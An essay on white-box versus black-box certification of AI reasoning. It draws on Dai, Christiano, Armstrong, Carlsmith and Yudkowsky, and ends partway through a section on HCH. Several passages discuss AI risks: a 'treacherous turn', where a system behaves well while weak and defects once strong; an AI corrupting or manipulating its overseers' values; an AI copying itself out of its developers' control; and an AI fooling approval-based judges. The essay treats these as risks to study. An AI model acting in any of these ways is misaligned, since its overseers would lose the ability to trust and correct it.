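# White-Box and Black-Box Understanding of AI Reasoning: When Each Is Achievable and What Each Can Certify

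## Two ways to understand a reasoning process

A reasoning process takes in a question and arrives at an answer by way of intermediate steps. A court is one, and so is a committee, a person working through a tax return, or a computer program. There are two quite different things one can know about such a process. White-box understanding is knowing how the process reaches its results, well enough to say why each step is sound. Black-box understanding is knowing only which results the process gives for which inputs. The words come from software testing, where a tester either reads the code or works only with what goes in and what comes out. ("Clear box" would be the better name, since nobody can see into a white box either, but the usage has stuck.)

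Much everyday trust relies on black-box understanding. An experienced doctor may recognise a disease at a glance without being able to say how, and patients trust the diagnosis because earlier ones turned out right. Which kind of understanding to ask for has become a pressing question in artificial intelligence because most current systems use neural networks. Engineers fit the numbers inside a network to data until its answers are good, but nobody writes down the rule it follows to produce them.

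### A program that awards grants

Suppose a foundation uses a program to decide which grant applications to fund. The program splits each application into three sub-questions. Is the project within the foundation's field? Can the applicant carry it out for the amount requested? How large would the benefit be, on a scale from 0 to 10? The program then applies a fixed rule: fund the project if the first two answers are yes and the score is at least 7, and otherwise refuse.

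At the start, people write every part by hand. The field check compares a code on the application form with a list. The capacity check adds up the budget and looks up whether the applicant has already finished a project that cost at least half as much. The benefit score comes from a table of points. Each part is a transparent component, meaning it has a written rule that a person or a proof program can check.

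A year later the foundation drops the form and lets applicants write freely. A neural network now reads the text and answers the same three sub-questions, while the combining rule is unchanged. The network is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from rules someone wrote.

The foundation could prove that the hand-written program never funds a project whose field code is missing from the list, whatever the form contains. It can prove that the new program never funds a project unless the network has output yes for the field question. This second theorem also holds for every possible input, but it is about the network's outputs rather than the projects themselves. If the network misclassifies a film festival as a malaria trial, the foundation may well fund the festival, even though the proof is still valid.

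Even the hand-written version needs two separate checks. Algorithmic verification shows that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program is supposed to do. Philosophical verification shows that the intended steps are good reasoning. A program can pass either check and fail the other. If the capacity check compares a budget in Kenyan shillings with an earlier one in dollars, the reasoning is fine but the code is wrong. Even if the code is flawless, the rule shuts out every applicant who has never run a project before. No proof program can show whether that is a sensible test of capacity or just a way to keep funding the same people, so someone has to argue for the rule.

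### Dai's three approaches

The contrast between the two kinds of understanding, as it bears on machines that reason about hard questions, owes much to Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography. Dai (2013), in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, had a far grander program in mind than one that awards grants. He was thinking of an AI powerful enough to settle what becomes of the universe, and wanted it to do so with as little "astronomical waste" as possible, by which he meant value lost in comparison with the best outcome available. Such an AI would need correct answers in moral philosophy, which leans in turn on the philosophy of mind and on metaphysics. It would also need decision theory, epistemology and the philosophy of mathematics, or it might be stuck with bad decisions for eternity. All these subjects are full of open problems. Dai saw three ways for the builders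 to cope with that, and allowed that a real design might mix them:

- Normative AI. The builders solve the philosophical problems themselves, ahead of time, and code in the solutions.
- Black-box metaphilosophical AI. The builders program the AI to use the minds of one or more human philosophers to solve the problems, without knowing what "doing philosophy" actually is.
- White-box metaphilosophical AI. The builders come to understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm, and code in the algorithm.

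Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it succeed. In the smaller case of the foundation, the normative approach would be to decide in advance how to treat every possible kind of project. The black-box approach would be to pass the hard cases to a panel of trusted people, or to a simulation of them, and do whatever they conclude. The white-box approach would be to work out which features of the panel's deliberation make its conclusions good, and program those.

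Dai ranked the white-box approach first, though with little enthusiasm. He objected to normative AI because human philosophers have made slow progress over decades and centuries, and because people would need to anticipate every philosophical problem the AI might meet until the end of the universe. Some of these problems are foreseeable, such as what to make of agents who can copy themselves, but he worried about those nobody has thought of. His general objection to the black-box approach was that it is hard to test or debug something you don't understand. He also objected more specifically to designs like one by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. As Dai read that design, the AI would need superhuman power before it could work out what its philosophers would conclude, so there would be no safe way to test it and no clear reason why it would not cause a disaster in the meantime.

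For the white-box approach he had mainly an absence of bad news: few people had tried to solve metaphilosophy, so nobody had strong evidence that it is superhumanly difficult. He added at once that the lack of visible progress gave little ground for optimism, and concluded that people would probably have to become significantly smarter before they could solve any of this with high confidence. (Whether philosophy can be specified at all is still open; Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a recent interview with Dai, takes up the question of whether anyone must settle it before trusting AIs on the long-run future.)

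In the comments on the post, Dai gave a better argument for his ranking. With a white-box design, developers could start small, increase the computing power slowly, check whether the quality of the system's philosophy improves with it, and fix bugs, all while the system is too weak to outwit anyone.

Christiano, replying there, disagreed with both the list and its order. He thought there were options beyond the three approaches, and that his own designs would work with an AI of human or even subhuman ability, so testing could begin early. He considered normative AI by far the worst, because an error in it tends to produce a "treacherous turn", where a system behaves well while it is weak and stops doing so once it is strong, and because it has to work in environments that nobody anticipated. He ranked the white-box approach somewhere in between, and remarked that the arguments so far could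 only favour black-box designs, since nobody had yet offered any argument that another kind of system could work. That criticism seems fair, because Dai's case for the white-box approach is about what one could do with such an algorithm if one had it.

In the same discussion, Dai was also asked why people couldn't simply teach an AI to do philosophy, the way one teaches a student. He replied by asking how anyone would know that the AI had "fully learned it" and had not picked up some subtly wrong version. But he also said that if people looked inside the trained AI and made sure that the right thing was there, one could reasonably call that white-box too. So Dai's distinction depends on whether the builders understand what the system is doing, regardless of whether it was written by hand or learned.

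### Reading a system and understanding it

Stuart Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) distinguishes three grades of knowledge about an agent, two of which cover its internals. Black-box knowledge is the full map from inputs to outputs. White-box knowledge adds the algorithm, including which modules there are and what passes between them. Structured white-box knowledge also includes what the modules mean, with labels such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". One of Armstrong's readers compared white-box knowledge without these labels to having a program's source code and being able to run it step by step, but with every name replaced by a random string.

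Each level of knowledge corresponds to a level of access, and complete access at one level gives, in principle, complete knowledge at that level. In practice, black-box knowledge is a sample, because someone who can run the grant program on any text still cannot run it on every text. Moving from one level to the next is hard because many different algorithms produce the same behaviour, since one can always add machinery that doesn't affect the output. Many different sets of tags also fit the same algorithm. For example, swapping "beliefs" and "preferences" in Armstrong's diagram leaves its structure unchanged.

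Favouring simple hypotheses helps a good deal in inferring an algorithm from behaviour. Armstrong argues that it does not help in inferring what the algorithm means, because the simplest set of tags tends to be a silly one in which a single module contains nearly the whole agent. Outside knowledge about preferences narrows the choice, for instance that they change more slowly than beliefs. People have to supply this knowledge because they cannot get it by observing the agent.

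The foundation's engineers are in this position with their network. They have every weight, and for any application they can read every activation, the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. One group of those numbers might track whether the applicant can deliver, or whether the applicant writes like someone from a famous university, which gave nearly the same answers on past applications. The label "capacity" would fit the numbers in either case. It may also be that nothing in the network corresponds to capacity, and the engineers are only using the word to describe the network's output.

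White-box access, the ability to read a system's code, weights and activations, does not imply white-box understanding. Armstrong's middle grade is closer to access. White-box understanding requires his top grade and a further argument that the system's reasons are good ones. For example, someone could know that a module means "has finished a large project before" without knowing whether that is a good reason to award money.

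A readable answer also does not make the process behind it readable. A process is explicit if it goes through steps like those a person would take, and implicit if it predicts the result some other way. Independently of the process, the output may be explicit, as a stated answer, or implicit in how the system behaves. A network that replies "8 out of 10" gives an explicit output by an implicit process. A committee that argues in the open and keeps full minutes, but decides case by case and never states a policy, has an explicit process and an implicit output, because its policy exists only in the pattern of its decisions. Comparing a machine with a group of people by their outcomes requires outputs explicit enough to compare, and for large questions about values there may be none.

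### What a certificate contains

A certificate is more precise than a label like "trustworthy" or "verified". It consists of a stated claim about a process, the domain in which the claim holds, the assumptions it rests on, and the chance that it is wrong. Here is a certificate for each version of the grant program.

| | Hand-written version, certified by proof | Network version, certified by testing |
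|---|---|---|
| Claim | It never funds a project whose field code is not on the list | It disagrees with an expert panel on fewer than 1% of applications |
| Domain | Every possible form | Applications like last year's |
| Assumptions | The proof checker, compiler and hardware work; applicants enter the right code | The test cases are a random sample of last year's; the panel is the right standard; nobody has altered the network since |
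| Chance of being wrong | None, if the assumptions hold | Under 5% |

The 5% comes from a test on 300 randomly chosen applications in which the program and the panel never disagreed. A program that disagreed with the panel on at least 1% of applications would pass such a test with probability at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%.

The proof gives a stronger guarantee than the test within its domain, but it certifies something narrower. It also assumes that applicants enter the right code, and assumptions like that often fail. The test certifies something closer to what the foundation cares about, as long as next year's applications resemble last year's.

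Much of the disagreement between Dai and Christiano is about the domain a certificate covers. They discussed a thought experiment in which a person serves a superintelligent alien with foreign values. Dai thought he would probably serve it well while he was the less able of the two. But if the alien upgraded his mind beyond its own, he might act disastrously on a subtly wrong model of its values, and his earlier good conduct would have been poor evidence about that. So a certificate earned by a weak system does not extend to a strong one. Christiano answered that a flaw usually becomes noticeable slightly before anyone can exploit it, so a slightly weaker version of the system could give warning. If he is right, one can extend the domain step by step, but this fails if a flaw can become noticeable and exploitable at the same moment.

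### The two claims

With these terms it is possible to state two claims that people tend to run together.

The transparent-parts claim is that people can verify a reasoning process both philosophically and algorithmically if every part of it is transparent and a written rule combines the parts.

The opaque-parts claim is that if a reasoning process contains learned components that nobody understands, the only thing anyone can certify about its reasoning is that its outcomes have nearly the same distribution as those of an idealised human group.

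An idealised human group is an imagined group of people who deliberate under better conditions than real ones; Christiano's HCH (a tree of people who hand sub-questions down to one another) and Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (what people would want if they knew more and thought faster) are two proposals for it. The outcome distribution is the set of probabilities with which a process gives each possible final answer. Write P for the distribution of the process on a given case and H for that of the group. The usual measure of how far apart they are is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to the same event A:

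d(P, H) = max over A of |P(A) − H(A)|

If the program would fund a project with probability 0.7 and the group would fund it with probability 0.6, the distance is 0.1. A certificate of this kind bounds the average distance across the cases in the domain and gives the probability that the bound is wrong. The comparison has to be made case by case, because the program and the group can each fund 30% of all applications without ever choosing the same project.

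Neither claim appears in Dai's post. They sharpen his contrast but also reverse it. In his black-box approach, the black box is the human philosophers whom the AI consults. In the opaque-parts claim, the black box is the network, and humans are the standard of comparison, although nobody understands how they reason either. The claim is also stricter about learned systems than Dai was, since he was willing to count a trained AI as white-box once somebody had looked inside and understood it.

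The transparent-parts claim depends on two verifications, so it fails if either one fails. It would be false if competent people could inspect every line of a process and still not establish that its steps are good reasoning. One of Dai's commenters expected this in philosophy, arguing that what philosophers accept or reject depends on their values and not on any rule of inference. The claim would also be false if a process had readable parts but too many for anyone to check.

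The opaque-parts claim can be tested only if "opaque" describes what people understand about a component today. If the word meant "impossible to understand", nothing researchers found inside a network could count against the claim, because any part they came to understand would turn out not to have been opaque. On the first reading, any certificate for a process with opaque parts refutes the claim if it makes no use of a human group. For example, if the network reports that a budget adds up, anyone can check by doing the addition.

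A researcher at the Alignment Research Center, speaking for himself, describes a more ambitious candidate, a hoped-for method that would track the structure a model acquires during training and use it to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure on a given distribution of inputs. The estimate would be based on the model's internals, without anyone comparing its answers with a panel's. The method is still a research aim, but a working version would refute the claim outright.

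The claim could also fail if comparing outcomes turned out to certify too little. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai (2019) likened philosophy to a machine that may keep revising its answer indefinitely and never signals that it has finished. He argued that if we train a model on the machine's visible behaviour without understanding how the machine works, there is "no good way to know" that the model won't eventually reach different answers. A commenter proposed building successively better models of philosophical reasoning and checking them against each other and against held-out human reasoning. Dai replied that the models might fail on entire classes of philosophical problems that nobody would test for, because nobody would yet know they exist.

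## Philosophical argument: can good reasoning be specified?

Suppose the foundation asks a philosopher to certify the capacity check in its hand-written program, which looks for a finished project at least half as large. She has to explain why finishing a past project is a good sign of future capacity, and whether it is fair that the foundation's caution puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Whatever she answers, a colleague can ask why her reasons are good, and to reply, she needs a standard for what makes a reason good. White-box certification of reasoning therefore needs a theory of good reasoning, or at least enough of one to cover the steps being certified.

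Mathematicians have such a standard. A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule on a short written list. A reader can check each step against the rules without having an opinion about whether the theorem is true, and programs called proof checkers can do the same. Philosophers share the deductive part of this standard. For example, a program can confirm that if it is wrong to cause suffering for trivial reasons, and factory farming does so, then factory farming is wrong. But people who reject the conclusion hardly ever object to the inference. They reject a premise or say that "trivial" changes meaning partway through the argument, and nobody has a list of rules for settling those disputes.

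Dai described the gap in a comment on the April 2026 post *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*. He wrote that logic and set theory formalise mathematics and Solomonoff induction formalises science, but there is "nothing even remotely like them for philosophy". Solomonoff induction is an idealised prediction rule that treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. It gives a program of length n bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, discards programs that conflict with the data so far, and predicts with the rest. No computer can carry it out exactly. Dai calls both formalisations very far from perfect, but they are definite enough for people to identify their flaws.

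### What philosophers do, on Dai's account

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai describes philosophy in several overlapping ways rather than defining it. Philosophy is what people do with confusing questions, meaning those they have no established method for answering. It is also how they handle situations unlike any they have learned from. A machine-learning system extrapolates more or less at random when its input is unfamiliar, but a person asked whether insects deserve moral concern can notice that the question is strange, feel confused and start to reason.

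On this view philosophy may be a fully general way of solving problems, but a painfully slow one. So people have mostly used it to find faster methods. They stopped doing physics by philosophy and worked out scientific method, and they used philosophy to develop logic rather than to prove theorems one at a time. Solving metaphilosophy would mean doing the same for philosophy itself. (One commenter thought this far too generous: philosophers are good at asking questions and at cutting off a piece that some science can work on, and terrible at answering them.)

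Dai compares mathematics to the complexity class NP, the set of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly once found. A mathematician produces a proof, others perhaps find and fix a few flaws, and the debate is over. In philosophy, there may be no fixed number of rounds of argument and counterargument that settles every question.

The endlessly revising machine he compared philosophy to is Jürgen Schmidhuber's General Turing Machine. It counts as solving a problem if it edits its output only finitely many times and its final output is correct, even if it never halts. For example, to determine whether a program ever stops, the machine can print "no", run the program step by step, and change its answer to "yes" if the program stops. It makes at most one edit and always ends up right, although Alan Turing proved that no ordinary program can answer this question in every case. But someone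 who reads "no" after a billion steps cannot tell whether it is the final answer.

Every part of that machine is transparent, and we can prove that it converges on the truth, but we still cannot certify its current answer. If philosophy is like this, even a complete theory of philosophical reasoning might certify only that the process eventually converges on the truth, which is much less than most people would expect from the word "verified".

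Nobody knows what program human philosophers run either. Dai suggests a rough model with three parts: people propose ideas and arguments, evaluate those already proposed, and have a hidden state that changes with what they hear and affects how they do both. One approach would be to train a network on the evaluating part alone, then search for the arguments it scores highest. Dai gives this some chance of working, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that leaving out the other two parts is harmless. He doubts that machine learning could capture them, because there is little training data on how people come up with arguments and no way to observe the hidden state. The first reason looks weaker now that language models train on much of what people have written. The second has held up better, since published philosophy mostly records finished arguments and seldom how the writer changed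 her mind.

### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, built a case about AI risk on this picture. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A good long-term future depends on getting many philosophical questions right.
2. Humans find these questions very hard and are not close to answering them.
3. Only a few known routes would get them answered once powerful AI exists.
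4. Every one of those routes looks difficult.

So AI could turn out badly even if engineers solve the rest of the safety problem. The known routes to answering the philosophical questions include the three approaches of 2013. Other people later suggested a "long reflection", in which humanity halts technological progress and spends thousands or even millions of years on the questions, and corrigible AI, which accepts correction from the people in charge of it. If enough of those people care about philosophy, they can eventually get the answers.

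One commenter distrusted the third premise because he thought arguments that there are "only N ways" to do something usually reveal a lack of imagination. He said Soviet physicists had rejected a whole approach to quantum theory for years over a seemingly unavoidable difficulty, yet it later yielded the most precise theory in physics. Dai answered that he had never called his list complete, but that if people search for some time and every plausible solution seems hard, this is useful evidence that the problem is hard. This is evidence, but how useful it is depends on how many people have searched. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai (2023) complains that virtually nobody else is interested.

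Another commenter questioned the first premise, suggesting that a pretty good future might need rather little of this philosophy, even if an optimal one needs all of it. Dai conceded a significant chance that "we could just get lucky" like this, but he didn't want to rely on it. The commenter then accepted the argument as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, but not as showing that everything else is doomed without it. The premises support little more than this weaker conclusion.

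### Checking a theory of philosophy

Whether an algorithm does philosophy correctly is itself a philosophical question. If evaluators use the algorithm to answer it, a bad algorithm may well classify itself as correct. If they rely on their own judgement, their certification can be no more reliable than that judgement, which the algorithm was supposed to improve on. A reader raised this problem in a comment on Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, asking how we could ever know that we had "solved" metaphilosophy. Dai replied that he imagined understanding it at least as well as we now understand what doing mathematics or science consists of. His reply describes success but doesn't give a test for it.

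The objection is serious, but it also applies to logic, which people trust anyway. Any proof that the rules of logic preserve truth has to use logic. Lewis Carroll illustrated the difficulty in a comic 1895 dialogue in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but keeps demanding another premise stating that the conclusion follows.

Logicians never found a non-circular foundation for logic, but they had many inferences that nobody seriously disputed, and they discovered mistakes. Gottlob Frege believed in his system until 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that follows from its axioms in a few lines. Logicians also found that independent ideas agreed. Kurt Gödel proved around 1930 that, in the standard logic of "not", "and", "all" and "some", the statements derivable by the rules are exactly those that are true under every interpretation. In the same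 decade, several quite different definitions of "computable" proved equivalent. A critic of Dai's project cited this as an example of what it looks like to discover a correct way of thinking about something.

Philosophers have fewer ways to catch errors. They dispute many of the judgements they would test a theory against, and a commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* observed that contradictions don't show up as readily as in mathematics. Circularity alone doesn't make a theory of philosophy impossible to verify, but a wrong theory could keep passing circular tests for a long time without anyone noticing.

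In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed a way to accept this circularity. We justify rules of inference by their fit with the inferences we accept, and justify inferences by their fit with the rules, changing whichever we are less willing to keep. John Rawls later called the state in which the two fit "reflective equilibrium" and applied the idea to justice. Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) describes it as typical of how philosophers work. For example, someone proposes that knowledge is justified true belief. Someone else then imagines a person who reads the right time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. She has a justified true belief, but most people deny that she knows the time, so the definition has to change. In other cases people give up the intuition, as when someone who saw nothing wrong with eating meat decides after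 reflection that it is wrong. Intuitions carry real but limited weight, and the simplicity of the principles counts too.

A program could implement reflective equilibrium by searching for the set of principles and judgements with the best overall score, and programmers could verify its code. But somebody would still have to choose how much weight to give an intuition against a simple principle, and two people with the same intuitions but different weights may arrive at different moralities. Peter Singer objected in 1974 that the method makes the right theory depend on whose judgements one starts from. A commenter on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* cited Singer among other critics and warned that it might be a philosophical mistake to build reflective equilibrium into the definition of the philosophy that AIs should do.

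### Leaving the philosophy for later

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was preparing a newsletter item on Dai's argument, was most optimistic about corrigible AI, which accepts correction from its overseers. He thought that if enough of the overseers care about the hard questions, they can work on those questions afterwards. He added that he was very uncertain and that the problem could use more thought.

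Dai objected that the AI might corrupt the overseers' values in the meantime, either by accident or because someone uses it to do so. Shah considered deliberate corruption mainly a problem of incentives, to be handled by policy. For accidental corruption, he relied on cautious overseers telling the AI to be careful. Dai doubted that caution would be enough. Companies compete for customers, so their AIs will tend to do what incautious users want, and if the companies kept control, they would have enough power to corrupt them. In a fast-moving world, the AI would also have to keep asking its overseers what they want, and asking might change their answers. Shah suggested that the AI wait to ask such questions until it had helped the overseers develop a theory of value corruption.

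Shah then asked why the overseers and the AI couldn't solve metaphilosophy together. Dai replied that this was circular again, because solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. He argued that if people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, the AI probably won't help much either, especially compared with how much it speeds up technology.

Shah pointed out that this could mean two things. Metaphilosophy might be too hard for AI to help with whether or not anyone works on it now, which would give no reason to start. Or AI might be unable to help because people hadn't worked on it first, but he saw no argument for believing this. He thought AI might even narrow the gap between technology and philosophy, because humans are only just capable of philosophy and that may leave more room to improve. He called these intuitions "extremely fragile and probably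 wrong".

Shah has the stronger argument on this point, but Dai's worry about timing remains, because overseers whose values have already shifted may see nothing to correct. Shah's plan also needs a smaller specification, since it requires showing only that the AI accepts correction and leaves its overseers' judgement intact, not that it reasons well about philosophy. But the part about judgement requires telling a good argument from a merely persuasive one, which is the ability Dai hoped a solution to metaphilosophy would provide.

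### Whether philosophy needs its own method

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* describes the view of Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, that philosophy is a science and differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another. He thinks it advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers rather than through visionary leaps. If so, AIs that can automate mathematics and physics should also be able to automate philosophy, with many copies working on subproblems in parallel. The post presents this view so that others will consider it, but says Dai is more likely to be right. Dai asks why, if philosophy is like other sciences, people understand its nature so much less well. Another commenter attributed the difference to the subject matter. Geometers fix what they mean by "point" and "line" and move on, while philosophers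 also have to study how people form such categories, and can only do so by using categories.

Williamson's view, if correct, would be good news about what AI can do, but it would not supply a white-box certificate. Chemists check a result by repeating the experiment, not by comparing each thought that led to it with a written method. A critic of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* wanted philosophy to work in much the same way. He argued that humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, so a would-be philosopher may learn more by building a company than by thinking in isolation. Dai asked him which philosophical questions this would clarify and whether he had examples of people who had done it. The critic said that acting in the world had clarified a lot for him, from practical decisions to his own values, but he named no philosophical problem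 that anyone had solved that way. He also thought there might be no "right way" to do philosophy, which Dai agreed was possible.

Thane Ruthenis has tried to write a specification down. Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, a prize-winning competition essay, proposes that the core of philosophical reasoning is finding a new ontology, a set of concepts that divides some part of reality into pieces people can study separately. He borrows the mathematics from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Let L₁, …, Lₙ be detailed facts about a system and H a summary of it. H is a good summary if the details are roughly independent of one another once we know H:

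P(L₁, …, Lₙ | H) ≈ P(L₁ | H) × … × P(Lₙ | H)

For a spinning gear, L₁ to Lₙ might describe small patches of metal, and H would include the material and the speed of rotation. Once we know H, one patch tells us almost nothing more about another. The same H should also work for other systems of the same kind. The theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, failed this requirement because phlogiston had to have positive mass to explain some experiments and negative mass to explain others. Ruthenis counts finding a new H as philosophy and applying an existing one as ordinary thinking, however clever.

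This is more definite than anything in Dai's posts, and someone could program the test. But it tests results, and how people search for H remains mostly unexplained. Ruthenis suspects semi-random trial and error, helped by unknown heuristics. He also leaves open how to choose the facts L. The test fits some parts of philosophy better than others. The formula can favour "molecule" over "phlogiston", but it is hard to see which facts would have to become independent for us to conclude that experiments on pigs are wrong.

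### Trust from a track record

Perhaps nobody needs a theory of good reasoning. Reliabilism is the view in epistemology that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. Bishop and Trout (2002), in *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, give the approach strong empirical support. They review statistical prediction rules, which are often no more than weighted sums:

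P = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + w₄c₄

A rule for predicting the price of a red Bordeaux might use the age of the vintage and some facts about the region's climate as the cues c₁ to c₄, with weights w₁ to w₄ that fit past auction prices. A rule like this accounts for 83% of the variation in price. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared such rules with human experts across 20 studies. By 1986 there were scores of comparisons, on subjects from football results to liver disease, and he wrote that hardly half a dozen showed even a weak tendency in the experts' favour. Experts who see a rule's prediction and may overrule it do worse than the rule alone, because they treat too many cases as exceptions.

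These rules are transparent in the sense that anyone can read the formula, but people trust them because of their results. For many social predictions the exact weights hardly matter, so it would be hard to defend a particular weight as good reasoning. Bishop and Trout also argue that the sense of having understood something is a poor sign that one has, which is a problem for philosophical verification. In one experiment, people who put their odds of being right at 100 to 1 were right 73% of the time. A panel that finds every step of a process convincing may only be reporting a sense of understanding.

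Fitting the wine formula required a list of prices. A track record can exist only where someone knows the right answers to past cases, and philosophers have no list of right answers. Carlsmith contrasts philosophy with forecasting and with safety arguments for new AI systems. Those are hard to evaluate in advance, but researchers can practise on shorter forecasts and lower-stakes systems. In philosophy, and especially in ethics, he thinks researchers "never get any empirical feedback of this kind". They can see which views people converge on, but not whether those views are true.

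Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism (2018) to justify trust in computer simulations that nobody can follow in detail. It draws on four sources of support: verification and validation, robustness tests, the history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. Without an answer key, engineers can still verify that the code implements the intended model and check whether rewording a moral question changes the reply. But replies can be consistent and still wrong. Validation and a record of successes both require known outcomes, and philosophers, the experts on philosophical questions, disagree with one another.

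One could still build a partial track record from questions that used to belong to philosophy and now have accepted answers, such as what a computation is. A system that did well on those without having seen the answers would deserve some extra trust. How much is unclear, because the settled questions were probably the easiest to settle. Bishop and Trout similarly complain that historians of science take their case studies mostly from dead scientists, who make up only about 10% of all the scientists who have ever lived.

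The blog post *Can AI do philosophy?* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) is more hopeful. It grants that answers in philosophy are generally unverifiable, but argues that humans presumably know some philosophy and that an AI can plausibly mimic whatever allows them to know it. This may well be right about what AI will be able to do, but it doesn't explain how to recognise an AI that has succeeded. Researchers at Forethought have discussed on their podcast whether people could even tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy.

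### Carlsmith and Dai in 2026

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks much of this sets a higher standard than necessary. He argues that people need to take the next few steps well, not solve philosophy before building advanced AI. Nor do they have to "meta-solve" it, which would mean being confident about which procedure would solve it. An AI doesn't need sophisticated philosophy to classify killing everyone, or copying itself out of its developers' control, as unacceptable. Developers could therefore start with AIs that reliably avoid such actions and use their help with the subtler questions.

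Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation. A very capable AI may foresee that its overseers will answer A if it puts a question one way and B if it puts it another way. It can't find out which way is manipulative by asking them, since their answer may also depend on how it asks. Here, he argues, the AI has to extend human concepts as humans would on reflection. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be capable of this and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. He calls the goal "human-like" philosophy rather than "correct" philosophy because he suspects that some questions, particularly in ethics, have no answer that every rational being would reach.

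If there is no correct answer, certifying an AI would mean showing that its reasoning meets a standard certain humans would endorse, and a theory of good reasoning would be partly a description of those humans. To find out whether an AI meets that standard, Carlsmith recommends training on first-rate examples of people reasoning through new cases, experiments on how AIs generalise, and tools for inspecting how they reason.

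Dai replied, in the comments on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, that this does not take the difficulties seriously enough. He argued that human feedback is slow and expensive and has no ultimate grounding that anyone can trust. Human judges are not safe against an AI that optimises for their approval with superhuman skill, and an AI might seem competent at philosophy while lacking important parts of it. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he writes that people may be unable to defend against manipulation by AI without solving metaphilosophy. He lists this with other dangers and thinks at least one of them will likely stay unsolved unless AI development pauses for a long time, perhaps decades. In his interview with Forethought, he discussed whether well-designed institutions could be enough for a good future if philosophers never converge.

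Dai's last objection to Carlsmith is about which humans the AI should resemble. People disagree so much about philosophy, even within a single tradition, that many of their beliefs and ways of arguing must be wrong. Developers could impose their own tradition, try to have AIs reproduce the whole range of human philosophies, or look for a compromise. Dai finds none of these options acceptable. A system that reproduced the range exactly would hold each mistaken view as often as humans do.

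## Philosophical argument: an idealised human group as the standard

When nobody can say why a process reaches its answers, and there is no list of right answers, a certifier can still compare the process's answers with what people would conclude. Most of us have some trust in human deliberation, at least when it goes well, and the foundation relies on this trust when it compares its network with an expert panel.

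A real panel is a poor standard for hard questions, though, because its members get tired, lack relevant facts and defer to whoever sounds most confident. So several people have proposed idealised groups. Their proposals differ on who belongs to the group, what to improve about its situation, and what counts as its answer.

### Why the standard is a distribution

Ten well-informed people might be given a year to decide whether insects deserve moral concern. If their deliberation could be repeated from the start, a persuasive member might bring up pain on the first morning of one run. In another, she might have a cold and say little that week, and the discussion would go elsewhere. If 70 of 100 runs ended in yes and 30 in no, the group would have a 70% probability of concluding yes and a 30% probability of concluding no, rather than a single conclusion it would always reach.

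Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, calls this "spread". Someone may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random or that nobody can compute. His larger example is Fred, a hunter-gatherer who studies for years until he can write the code for a safe AI. If those years happened again, Fred would write different code and probably create a different AI. Making people wiser doesn't always reduce the spread, because someone who is unsure what kind of person to become may face one decision that affects millions of later ones.

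A program that answers yes with probability 0.7 matches the ten people exactly, so its total variation distance from them is zero. A program that always answers yes has a distance of 0.3. Real groups also vary between runs, so a tester needs many samples even to describe one group.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knew this and wanted to help Fred wouldn't just hand him box A. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A and his volition is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

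Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to everyone alive. An AI would model people's minds and work out what they would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. For example, suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but also wishes he were free of hatred. The AI would extrapolate a Fred with less hatred and find that he no longer wants to kill anyone. Yudkowsky included the condition about growing up together because people change one another's minds, and he didn't want to extrapolate each person in isolation.

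The AI would then look for wishes that cohere, and this is not a majority vote. A weak, confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. A wish also counts for less if it contradicts itself, if it has a large spread, or if it would be hard to explain to the person who supposedly has it. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. (Yudkowsky had second thoughts about building these rules in from the start before he had finished the paper, and left both versions in.)

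The output is more a new procedure than a verdict on particular questions. Yudkowsky called his proposal an "initial dynamic", meant mainly to determine what code humanity would want the AI to run. That code may be quite different from extrapolated volition.

He also treated spread in outcomes differently from the opaque-parts claim. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, his AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut down. A system that only matched the outcome distribution would pick one of the possible futures at random, with the right odds, which would be a poor way to respect people who haven't decided.

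### HCH

Christiano wanted something easier to define. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), he imagines a person called Hugh who has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult further copies.

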